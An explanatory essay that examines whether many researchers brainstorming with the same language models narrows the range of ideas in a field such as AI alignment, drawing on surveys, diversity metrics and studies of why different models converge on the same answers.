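# Does brainstorming with the same AI models narrow a research field? Evidence, theory and the case of AI alignment

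## The claim and the steps of the argument

Homogenization is a drop in the variety of ideas a group produces, compared with what the same people would have produced otherwise. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, could cause it in science because researchers in many fields now consult the same few models, and some ask them what to work on.

In a hypothetical case, a hundred researchers in one field each ask one of three popular AI models for a project idea. Each gets a clear, feasible idea, perhaps better than their own, but about sixty of them get one of the same five ideas. Nobody notices the overlap, because each researcher sees only their own conversation. Each idea looks fine on its own, so any problem would be the lack of variety across the whole group.

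### Models, samples and alignment

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer is therefore a sample from a distribution over possible answers. Two people who type the same question into the same model get samples from the same distribution, in which some answers are more likely than others.

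Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that next-token prediction itself favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers, and that a few commercial platforms then spread the result to everyone. The claim about next-token prediction needs some qualification, because a program that sampled faithfully from everything scientists have written would produce odd ideas about as often as scientists wrote them down. But companies train their models further to make them helpful, and this changes which answers are most likely. The distribution also depends on the prompt, so a researcher who pastes in unpublished results and a half-formed question draws from a different one than a researcher who just asks for a project idea.

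To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the hundred researchers asks a model for a research direction, meaning a line of work that several projects could share, such as a problem together with a way of attacking it. Each model returns five common directions with probability 12% each and forty others with probability 1% each. Two researchers will then get the same direction with probability 5 × 0.12² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.076. A hundred researchers make 4,950 pairs, so about 376 pairs should match. If the researchers had instead picked at random from fifty equally likely directions, without a model, about 99 pairs would have matched. In a real field, nobody knows this baseline in advance. Scientists also follow fashions, and where they already cluster more than the models' answers do, asking a model would spread them out.

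AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check their work directly. Some try to interpret a network's internal computations. Others look for training methods that stay reliable under pressure, build tests for deception, or prove theorems about idealized agents. They disagree about which of these approaches will matter and what would count as a solution, which is roughly what people mean when they call the field preparadigmatic.

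### The argument

The case for concern has four premises.

1. Models' proposals cluster. When many people ask for research ideas, a few directions make up much of what comes back, and models from different companies favour many of the same ones.
2. Researchers take up what the models propose, often enough to change what they work on.
3. Nothing offsets this, so the field's spread of directions shrinks.
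4. In a field without agreed methods, the loss from a narrower spread outweighs the gain from better individual ideas.

If all four steps hold, brainstorming with the same models leaves such a field worse off, even though it helps each person who does it. The argument depends on every step, and the steps require very different kinds of evidence.

Clustering is the easiest step to test, because an experimenter can put the same request to several models thousands of times and compare the answers with one another and with ideas from scientists. Overlap between models matters as much as repetition within one model. In the example, all three models had the same favourites. If each model had its own directions instead, with none in common, two researchers could match only if they picked the same model. The chance of a match would drop from 7.6% to about 2.5%, barely above the baseline of 2%.

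The evidence on uptake comes from surveys, logs of what people type, and experiments in which some people brainstorm with a model and others without one. If a share *u* of the researchers follow the model and the rest spread evenly over fifty directions, including the model's forty-five, the chance that two researchers match is 0.02 + 0.056*u*². The excess grows with the square of *u* because the model makes a match more likely only when both researchers follow it. Among the hundred researchers, this adds about 277 matching pairs at full uptake, 69 at half uptake and 17 at a quarter. Learning that most scientists use AI therefore settles very little without knowing how many of them let it pick the topic.

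Several things could offset this pull. A researcher who suspects that everyone has heard the same suggestion may drop it, reviewers want novelty, and a model can help a chemist into an area of statistics that she would never have entered alone. To see whether these effects cancel the pull across whole fields, we would naturally compare publications from before and after the models arrived. But fields also converge for reasons unrelated to brainstorming. Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering*, surveyed 457 software engineering researchers in mid-2025 and found that 58% felt pressure to link their research to generative AI, or to work with AI researchers, to stay relevant, make progress or win funding. One respondent complained that the community had become a second-class AI community. Such pressure would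 narrow a field even if no one in it ever asked a chatbot for a topic.

Data alone cannot settle the last premise, that the narrowing does harm. If the popular ideas are much better than those people would have chosen alone, a crowded field may still learn faster than a scattered one, so someone could accept that models narrow research and still reasonably deny the harm. The relevant work is mostly theoretical: mathematical models of how scientific communities divide their effort, and arguments about what kind of field alignment is.

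### Where the worry comes from

The idea predates chatbots and began with hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that when firms compete for the same candidates, sharing an algorithm can leave the firms worse off, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. This can happen without the more familiar danger, a shock that makes the shared algorithm fail. The worry about research ideas is similar, in that advice can be good for each researcher who follows it but bad for the field as a whole.

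In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied people whom every employer or lender rejects. They divided the observed share of applicants rejected everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. For example, if two banks each reject 20% of applicants, independent decisions would lead both banks to reject the same 4%. If both actually reject 12%, the ratio is 3. Any claim about overlap in research ideas needs a similar comparison, because some overlap always happens by chance.

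They then tested whether shared components raise the ratio. In one set of experiments, they trained simple classifiers for several prediction tasks on credit and census data, using either the same records for every task or separate records from the same pool. Sharing records usually, but not always, made the classifiers fail on the same people more often. The error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical, so checking only each classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

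The results for sharing a model were less consistent. On images of faces, classifiers that Bommasani and colleagues built on one large shared model were less alike in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what they had predicted. Failures were more alike when developers froze the shared model and added a thin layer on top than when they retrained all of it. These models were small by today's standards, and loan rejections are very different from research ideas. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that everyone who uses the same model gets the same outcome, since what each user adds may matter a good deal.

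The version about science itself comes from Messeri and Crockett's *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024). They compare a scientific monoculture to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. In science, a monoculture forms when one approach to producing knowledge spreads at the expense of the alternatives. AI tools can contribute by favoring the questions and methods that suit them, or the standpoints embedded in them. Messeri and Crockett also describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are searching all the testable hypotheses but are searching only those that AI tools are good at testing. If they are right, a field could narrow without its members noticing.

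They discuss AI as an "Oracle" that digests the literature and generates hypotheses, but most of the narrowing they describe comes from methods rather than brainstorming. When a method becomes cheap, people ask the questions they can answer with it. Their example is social science, where questionnaires became more common and direct measures of behaviour less common after studies moved online. Some recent evidence suggests a similar tilt with AI. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the Anthropic Institute of 207,049 research sessions with Claude, in which scientists used AI most where the model already did well and less on the problems they called hardest. However, it is also sensible to use a tool where it works, and the pattern does not show that anyone changed their question.

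Messeri and Crockett argue from philosophy and psychology and do not measure narrowing in any field. They also hold that more sophisticated models will not remove the illusions. This is plausible for overconfidence but less clear for brainstorming, because a model that gave each person a different good idea would make the first premise false.

Feng and Liu (2026) have since raised the same concern in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, listing convergent thinking among the harms of research in which AI agents search the literature, write the code and draft the paper. In their scheme the human still supplies the ideas, so any narrowing would have to come from something else, such as which papers the agent finds.

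### What researchers use models for

It is now common for researchers to use AI in some way. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had tried generative AI in their research. Anthropic recruited them for a study that offered Claude accounts, so they were probably more curious about AI than most social scientists. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2026) has a broader but older sample. Among 6,215 researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies in June 2024, about 26% used AI tools at least daily and 22% never used them for work. By September 2026, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) had reported that nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed used AI daily.

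Most of this use is for code and prose. Among the social scientists, 77% of those who used AI without coding agents (tools that write and run analysis code on their own) had it generate code, as did 97% of those who used such agents. Editing prose was the next most common use, followed by advice on methods and background on earlier research. It isn't obvious how generating code or copy-editing would narrow the range of topics, but advice on methods might narrow the range of research directions, since a direction includes how a problem is approached.

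It is harder to measure how much researchers use AI for ideas, partly because surveys define that category differently. Trinkenreich and colleagues sorted 243 uses described by software engineering researchers and put 39% under writing, 24% under data analysis and 21% under idea generation. But the idea generation category also includes finding and summarizing papers, and one respondent said they used AI to refine ideas, not for the first brainstorm. Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, a news item from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a survey of about 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI, mostly to find and summarize literature, and they preferred to do the creative work themselves.

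*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, classified over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages, but 68% of the scientists had also used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. That figure counts anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study period. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西, breaks down the idea-related messages. Scientists wanted help with a specific question in about 35% of them, asked for improvements to an existing idea in 36%, and asked ChatGPT to propose research questions in 23%.

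That 23% of messages most closely resembles the hundred researchers. It is a minority, but its timing matters, because Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask for proposals while they are still exploring directions, and mostly supply their own question once they have settled on one. The figure cannot be used as *u* in the formula above because it is a share of messages rather than people, the sample consists of scientists who signed up for ChatGPT, and an automatic classifier sorted the messages without anyone reading them. Scientists who ask for a proposal also may not adopt it. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and a model's suggestion may be added to it.

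Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, responded to the OpenAI study by saying she worried that research could concentrate on the same hot topics (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). In the same article, Liao said it was an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

Authors' own disclosures are so far a poor guide to whether their research ideas came from AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected 12,577 disclosures from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 96.5% mentioned editing and 16.1% mentioned code. Almost half listed things the authors had not used AI for. One statement, which denies that a language model had any part in the ideation, appears word for word in 95 submissions with no authors in common, and a detector of AI-written text flagged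 it as AI-written. It is more likely that people copied the statement from a template than that a chatbot gave 95 identical answers, but in either case it is little evidence of where the ideas in those papers came from. The sample disclosure in ICLR's newer instructions for authors does mention research ideas from language models and how the authors checked them for plagiarism.

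## How the diversity of a set of research ideas is measured

In the example of the hundred researchers, two people either had the same direction or they didn't. Real ideas are paragraphs of text, and no two are exactly alike. To measure whether models' proposals cluster, researchers have to decide how similar two ideas are, then combine thousands of these comparisons into one number.

A set of ideas can be diverse in several ways, which a single number can hide. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework from the study of science and technology that separates three of these: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The four measures below depend on these to different degrees, so they can give conflicting results for the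 same field.

### Four measures

Most studies start by turning each idea into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the text. A program trained on large amounts of text produces the embeddings, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Each embedding defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

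The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance, the average cosine distance over all pairs in the set. For N ideas with embeddings z₁ to z_N, all of length 1, it is

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses mean pairwise distance to measure the diversity of research ideas from ten language models. The weakness of this measure is that a few large distances can make up for many small ones. Suppose a hundred researchers split evenly between two directions 0.9 apart, and everyone within a direction has the same idea. The mean pairwise distance is 0.45. It is also 0.45 if they split evenly over ten directions, each 0.5 from the others. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a geometric example with 16 points in a square. Placing four points on each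 corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points evenly over the square gives only 0.71.

Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences whose variety, balance and disparity they controlled. They advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, and found that several other measures ranked the sets more accurately. But how much less accurate it was depended on the embedding model, and nobody has repeated the test on research proposals, which are much longer than a sentence.

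A second approach is to count the distinct ideas after merging near-duplicates. With a similarity threshold τ, the count is

U = the number of ideas i for which zᵢ · zⱼ ≤ τ for every earlier idea j.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used this rule with a threshold of 0.8 and found about 200 distinct ideas among 4,000 that a model had generated on a topic. Such a count is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the threshold. *CREDENCE* (2026), which looks for repeated factual claims, settled on 0.92. At 0.80 the program also merged different facts about the same person, such as a birth year and the start of a reign. At 0.95 it missed obvious paraphrases. These values are for one embedding model and may not suit another. The count can also depend on the order of the ideas. If B resembles both A and C, but A and C do not resemble each other, the rule finds one distinct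 idea in the order A, B, C and two in the order A, C, B.

The count also ignores popularity, since a direction with eighty followers adds no more to it than a direction with one. The effective number corrects this. If pₖ is the share of ideas in category k, then

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and the effective number is exp(H).

H is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all categories have equal shares. Ecologists use exp(H) to measure the effective number of species in a habitat. If exp(H) is 7, the set is as diverse as one with seven equally common categories.

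Computing the effective number requires sorting the ideas into categories first. Splitting every direction into two equally popular halves doubles the number, even though nobody's work has changed. The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so ten variants of one technique score the same as ten unrelated research programmes. *The Vendi Score* (2022) avoids both problems by computing the entropy from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the items, without using categories. As *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains, the result is the number of completely dissimilar items that would be equally diverse. The drawback is that the result depends entirely on the similarity scores.

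These choices can change the answer by a factor of two. For 73 website designs, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports 12.0 effective designs with a version of the Vendi score. Sorting the same sites into types gives 8.0 with Shannon entropy, or 6.0 with a formula that gives more weight to common types. This formula is 1 divided by the probability that two random picks match. In the opening example, two researchers who asked a model matched with probability 7.6%, so the formula would give about 13 effective directions out of 45.

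The fourth measure is the largest distance from the centre of the set. The centre c is the average of all the embeddings, and the measure is

R = max ‖zᵢ − c‖,

the ordinary straight-line distance from the centre to the farthest idea. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, call it "knowledge extent" and use it in a study of 41 million papers. It shows how far a field reaches, but a single unusual paper can determine the result. Larger sets are also more likely to contain such a paper, which is why Hao and colleagues compare random samples of 1,000 papers from each group.

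### The hundred researchers again

Suppose a hundred researchers work on ten directions. Everyone within a direction has the same idea, and any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The table shows how the four measures change as one direction becomes more popular and the remaining researchers spread over the other nine as evenly as possible.

| Researchers in the most popular direction | Distinct ideas | Effective number | Mean pairwise distance | Largest distance from the centre |
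|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (an even spread) | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 10 | 7.3 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

For the middle row, H = −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln(0.6/9) = 1.99, and exp(1.99) is 7.3. The count of distinct ideas does not change, because each direction still has at least one follower. When the popular direction grows from ten people to forty, the effective number drops by more than a quarter, but mean pairwise distance barely changes.

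The largest distance from the centre goes up as people crowd into one direction, because the centre moves towards them and away from the other nine directions. With 99 people in one direction and one person elsewhere, the measure would reach 0.99, and it would drop to zero when the last person joined the crowd. To guard against outliers, Su and colleagues describe a version that takes the 90th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum. It would handle the case of one person outside the crowd, but it gives the same values as the maximum in all three rows of the table. A fall in the largest distance is therefore a sign that a field has given up its outlying topics, but a field can be severely crowded even if the measure rises or stays the same.

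The effective number is probably the most useful of the four measures for the argument about brainstorming, provided that people can agree on the categories. It falls when researchers concentrate on a few directions, even if a few people still work on each of the others.

### Broader researchers, narrower field

All four measures are calculated for a set of ideas, so the result depends on whose ideas are included. Suppose three researchers each work on a different direction, A, B or C, and later all three work on both A and B. Each researcher has broadened from one direction to two, but the field has lost C. If projects in different directions are 0.5 apart and projects in the same direction are 0 apart, each researcher's two projects are now 0.5 apart, while the mean pairwise distance over all the projects in the field has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3.

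The three researchers could truthfully tell a survey that AI had widened their interests, and their publication lists would show the wider range. Someone would notice the loss of C only by pooling everybody's projects and comparing the pool with the earlier one. The reverse can also happen. If people who all work on both A and B each specialize in one topic, and one of them picks C, the field covers more topics even though each person covers fewer.

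Ideas that each look good can still be too alike as a group. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) treats ideas as something that can become congested, like a road, because an idea loses value when many others produce similar ones.

### Why similarity needs a baseline

If a hundred people propose a project on detecting deception in language models, every proposal will mention deception and language models, and all will be written in the same academic style and at roughly the same length. Embeddings reflect topic, style and length, so the proposals will have similar embeddings even if each contains a different idea.

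Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much sharing a prompt raises the similarity of answers, as part of re-examining a disputed claim that different models think alike. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, the level taken as a sign of convergence in the original study. A similarity of 0.75 is therefore ordinary for different ideas on the same prompt, even though it is far above the median for unrelated prompts.

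The effect is even stronger when researchers compare the centres of whole sets. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compared two reading lists for the same subfield, one fixed in advance and one found by an AI agent's search. The lists had almost no papers in common, but the similarity between their centres was 0.868, nearly as high as the 0.884 between two random halves of a single topic's papers. The high figure showed only that both lists were about the same subfield.

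A good baseline keeps the question, the format and the number of ideas the same, and changes only whether people had help from a model. Studies approximate this in different ways. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) matches each AI-generated idea with one human paper from the same research area. This controls for topic and sample size, but a published paper, unlike a fresh proposal, has been through months of work and peer review. Azad and Baten divide the diversity of a set of ideas by that of ideas from comparable people working unaided, so a value of 1 or more means the set is at least as diverse as theirs.

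Such people are getting harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but did not use the answers as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Wording, topic, method and assumption

Even with a good baseline, the result depends on what kind of similarity the embeddings capture. Two proposals can share their wording, topic, method or underlying assumptions. For example, two projects might both study deception in language models, one by looking for signs of lying in a model's internal computations and the other by building situations in which a model would benefit from lying. They share a topic but not a method. They may also share an unstated assumption that the systems worth worrying about will resemble today's language models.

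Embeddings are best at picking up wording and broad topic. Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, used citations among 3.58 million papers to group them into subfields, and then into much smaller groups that share a research agenda. He then found each paper's ten nearest neighbours according to four embedding models. About half of the neighbours (45–52%) came from the same subfield, but most had a different agenda (only 15–21% shared it). That is still hundreds of times better than chance, and a perfect score was impossible because many agendas contain fewer than ten other papers. The weakest of the four models was SPECTER2, from the same family as the one Hao and colleagues used to measure knowledge extent.

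Similarity in method is harder to measure than similarity in topic. *Beyond Single-Score Ranking* (2026) describes a test based on experts' separate ratings of how similar pairs of papers were in background, method and results. An earlier version of SPECTER was far worse at finding papers with a similar method than papers with a similar background. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare papers from 2026 on each aspect separately. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% addressed the same problem as at least one of their five nearest neighbours, but only 4% took the same approach. Some of that gap arises because an approach is more specific than a problem. Still, a field can look crowded by topic even when its researchers are trying many different methods.

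Diversity of assumptions is the hardest kind to measure. Embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that this makes them insensitive to negation and to opposites, which appear in the same contexts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Two alignment proposals that differ only in whether they expect a model's written reasoning to be honest could therefore look almost identical. Conversely, a project on interpretability and a project on training methods could be far apart in the embedding space and still both fail if an assumption they share is false. If neither text states the assumption, no embedding of the text can be expected to reveal it.

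The alternative is to have someone read the ideas and label their assumptions. The effective number then works as well for assumptions as for topics. But human judgments of similarity are subjective, and *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) points out that they don't scale to pools of a hundred ideas, because every pair must be compared. Labelling each idea once takes less work, and a language model could do it. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that using models to rate the similarity of models' answers is circular, because models give higher ratings to text that resembles their own. A model might also miss an assumption because its own answers rely on it.

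## Why different language models give similar answers

In the example of the hundred researchers, all three models favoured the same five directions. Competing companies build real models separately, but three things could plausibly make their favourites coincide. The models learn from much of the same text, companies then train them in ways that favour typical answers, and other models write some of the training text.

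### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers from different models shared phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. The 1,250 metaphors the models wrote about time seemed to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

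Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results in September 2026 and found no sign of two clusters. The original plot had reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, which preserved only 25–41% of the variation in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and other comparisons were rarer. Among the 617 answers with only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.9. In 2,150 answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

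So the answers were at least as concentrated as the original description suggested, but around one metaphor instead of two. Time was also a favourable example, because the answers about it were among the least varied for the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Their other main objection was about the baseline, because 20–32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas still pass the 0.8 threshold. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-prompt pairs passed, which is still two to three times as many. This remaining effect is hard to interpret because some of it comes from pairs that contain the same idea, and any group of people would also produce some such pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the conclusion that only changes in training could fix the problem, because rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity, though it did not clearly raise the number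 of distinct ideas.

The evidence still shows that models from several companies very often give the same answer to some open-ended requests. Neither team had a usable set of human answers, so neither could tell whether people's answers would have been more varied. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might well choose it most often too.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers and counting exact matches. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models up to eight times each. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and for 28 of the 96 requests a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Oak was just as dominant when the models could answer at any length, so the one-word format did not create this pattern, at least for trees.

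For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published records of what American students named first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. When naming a tree, only 31% of the students said oak first. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models had an effective number of 2.2 answers when each model got one vote, compared with 8.9 for the students. The comparison isn't exact, because the students answered around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. They were also a narrow group, so a broader population would probably have given even more varied answers. This is fairly strong evidence that models agree more than people do, at least on very simple questions.

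### Overlapping training text

The first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. The result is a base model, which continues a passage but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant. Developers pretrain their models on much of the same public text, so their base models could pick up the same associations.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for such shared favourites by asking three base models from different developers to complete metaphors on five topics. The completions were fairly varied after a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time". When they added "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, the models converged. The table shows each model's most common comparison with the added phrase.

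| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

The three models' most frequent answers matched for doubt and for language, were related for hope, and had nothing in common for nostalgia. Models therefore agree to some extent before companies train them to be assistants.

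It is less certain that the agreement comes from human writing. Recent web text contains many chatbot conversations, and a base model given "Sure! Happy to help." may continue as a chatbot would. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge, but they did not examine any model's training text.

The models also do not simply repeat the most common words. Parikh found that the most popular answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 answers for a vegetable were "carrot" and only four were "potato". If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%. Word frequency is a crude measure of how often people would give a word as an answer,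 but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else increases the top answer's share.

### Post-training that favours typical answers

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Later, people or other models compare answers and choose the better ones, and the company trains the model to produce answers like the ones chosen.

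A common version of this later stage gives each answer y a reward r(y). Training then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original distribution p(y). The best trade-off is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where q is the tuned distribution, β sets the size of the penalty, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Real training only approximates this solution.

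Now suppose that the people who compare answers prefer familiar ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and blames it for much of the loss of diversity in post-training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists it more cautiously, as one of several proposed causes. We can write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y),

where u(y) is the usefulness of the answer and the second term is a bonus for answers that were already likely. Substituting this into the first formula gives

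q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Training then raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is above 1 whenever there is any bonus for typicality, and the effect is often called sharpening.

For example, take four equally useful answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares, 0.30, gives about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. A smaller β or a stronger bias would raise the power further.

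| | Original | Power 2 | Power 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Answer D | 0.10 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |
| Chance that two people get the same answer | 30% | 39% | 66% |

Sharpening makes a single model more repetitive, but it does not necessarily make two models agree. Suppose a second model starts with the same probabilities, except that A and B are swapped. The two models' answers will match 29% of the time before sharpening and 34% at power 2. At power 10 they will match only 10% of the time, because each model almost always gives its own most likely answer. Sharpening therefore makes different companies' models agree mainly when their base models already rank the same answer first. However, if raters at different companies find the same answers familiar, the reward will make their models' answers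 more similar even when the base models rank different answers first.

Rewards probably account for less of the real convergence than the formula might suggest, because most of the change comes earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. Parikh tested several open models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. The largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the most popular answer among the 105 models 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and 58% and then 57% after the two later stages. Part of the first increase is just the model learning to answer questions at all. Fortier and colleagues also found that answers to the Artificial Hivemind requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages added little.

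Still, the effect of fine-tuning looked a lot like sharpening. The OLMo base model already ranked the most popular answer above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not change that figure. It did raise that answer's share of the leading candidates' total probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

The later stages seem to have some effect of their own. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared pairs of small open models, mostly before and after training on preferences. (They call this training "alignment", a narrower sense of the word than in the name of the research field.) They asked each model to play many people, who had to match words with colours and judge which animals or politicians were most alike. They measured how much these simulated people differed in their underlying concepts, beyond the random variation in each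 one's answers.

No model matched human diversity across the tasks, and preference training generally made the models less diverse, although one pair of models was a partial exception. On the colour task, the average drop was about 0.5 points, compared with a human score of 15.8. On the other task, the estimated probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of the same thing fell by about 0.08. For real people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The drops are small compared with the human scores, which fits the evidence that most of the convergence happens before preference training. Murthy and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

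For some questions, the final preference is extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a model should have chosen evenly among several options, it picked the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases, the preferred option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. Users of some models can make the probabilities more even by raising a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between two options, so odds of a million to one would still be a thousand to one.

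Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers by chance. In an experiment in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), two types of answer began with equal probability and earned equal rewards. Because each training step used a limited sample, one type got ahead by chance. Once the other was so rare that a sample would contain fewer than one example on average, it seldom recovered. This could make each model more repetitive, but chance doesn't explain why models from different companies would settle on the same answer.

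Some features of current assistants add to the effect. Many can reason at length before they answer, and Parikh found that this made 22 of 25 models more conventional. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also tended to be more conventional than older ones, but several recent Claude models were less conventional than their predecessors.

### Models trained on other models' output

Companies increasingly use models to write training examples. If several companies use the same model for this, or train on web pages that it wrote, their models may learn to repeat its most common answers. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why different companies' models give similar answers, but they could not check it because most companies keep their training data secret.

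When asked to "pick a word", the 105 models in Parikh's census answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave that answer in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so in 27 of 198. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and some of those contain an imaginary random-word tool, written by a model, that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. These examples may have taught the model the answer, but the evidence is only a correlation, and the next two stages of training made the answer rarer again.

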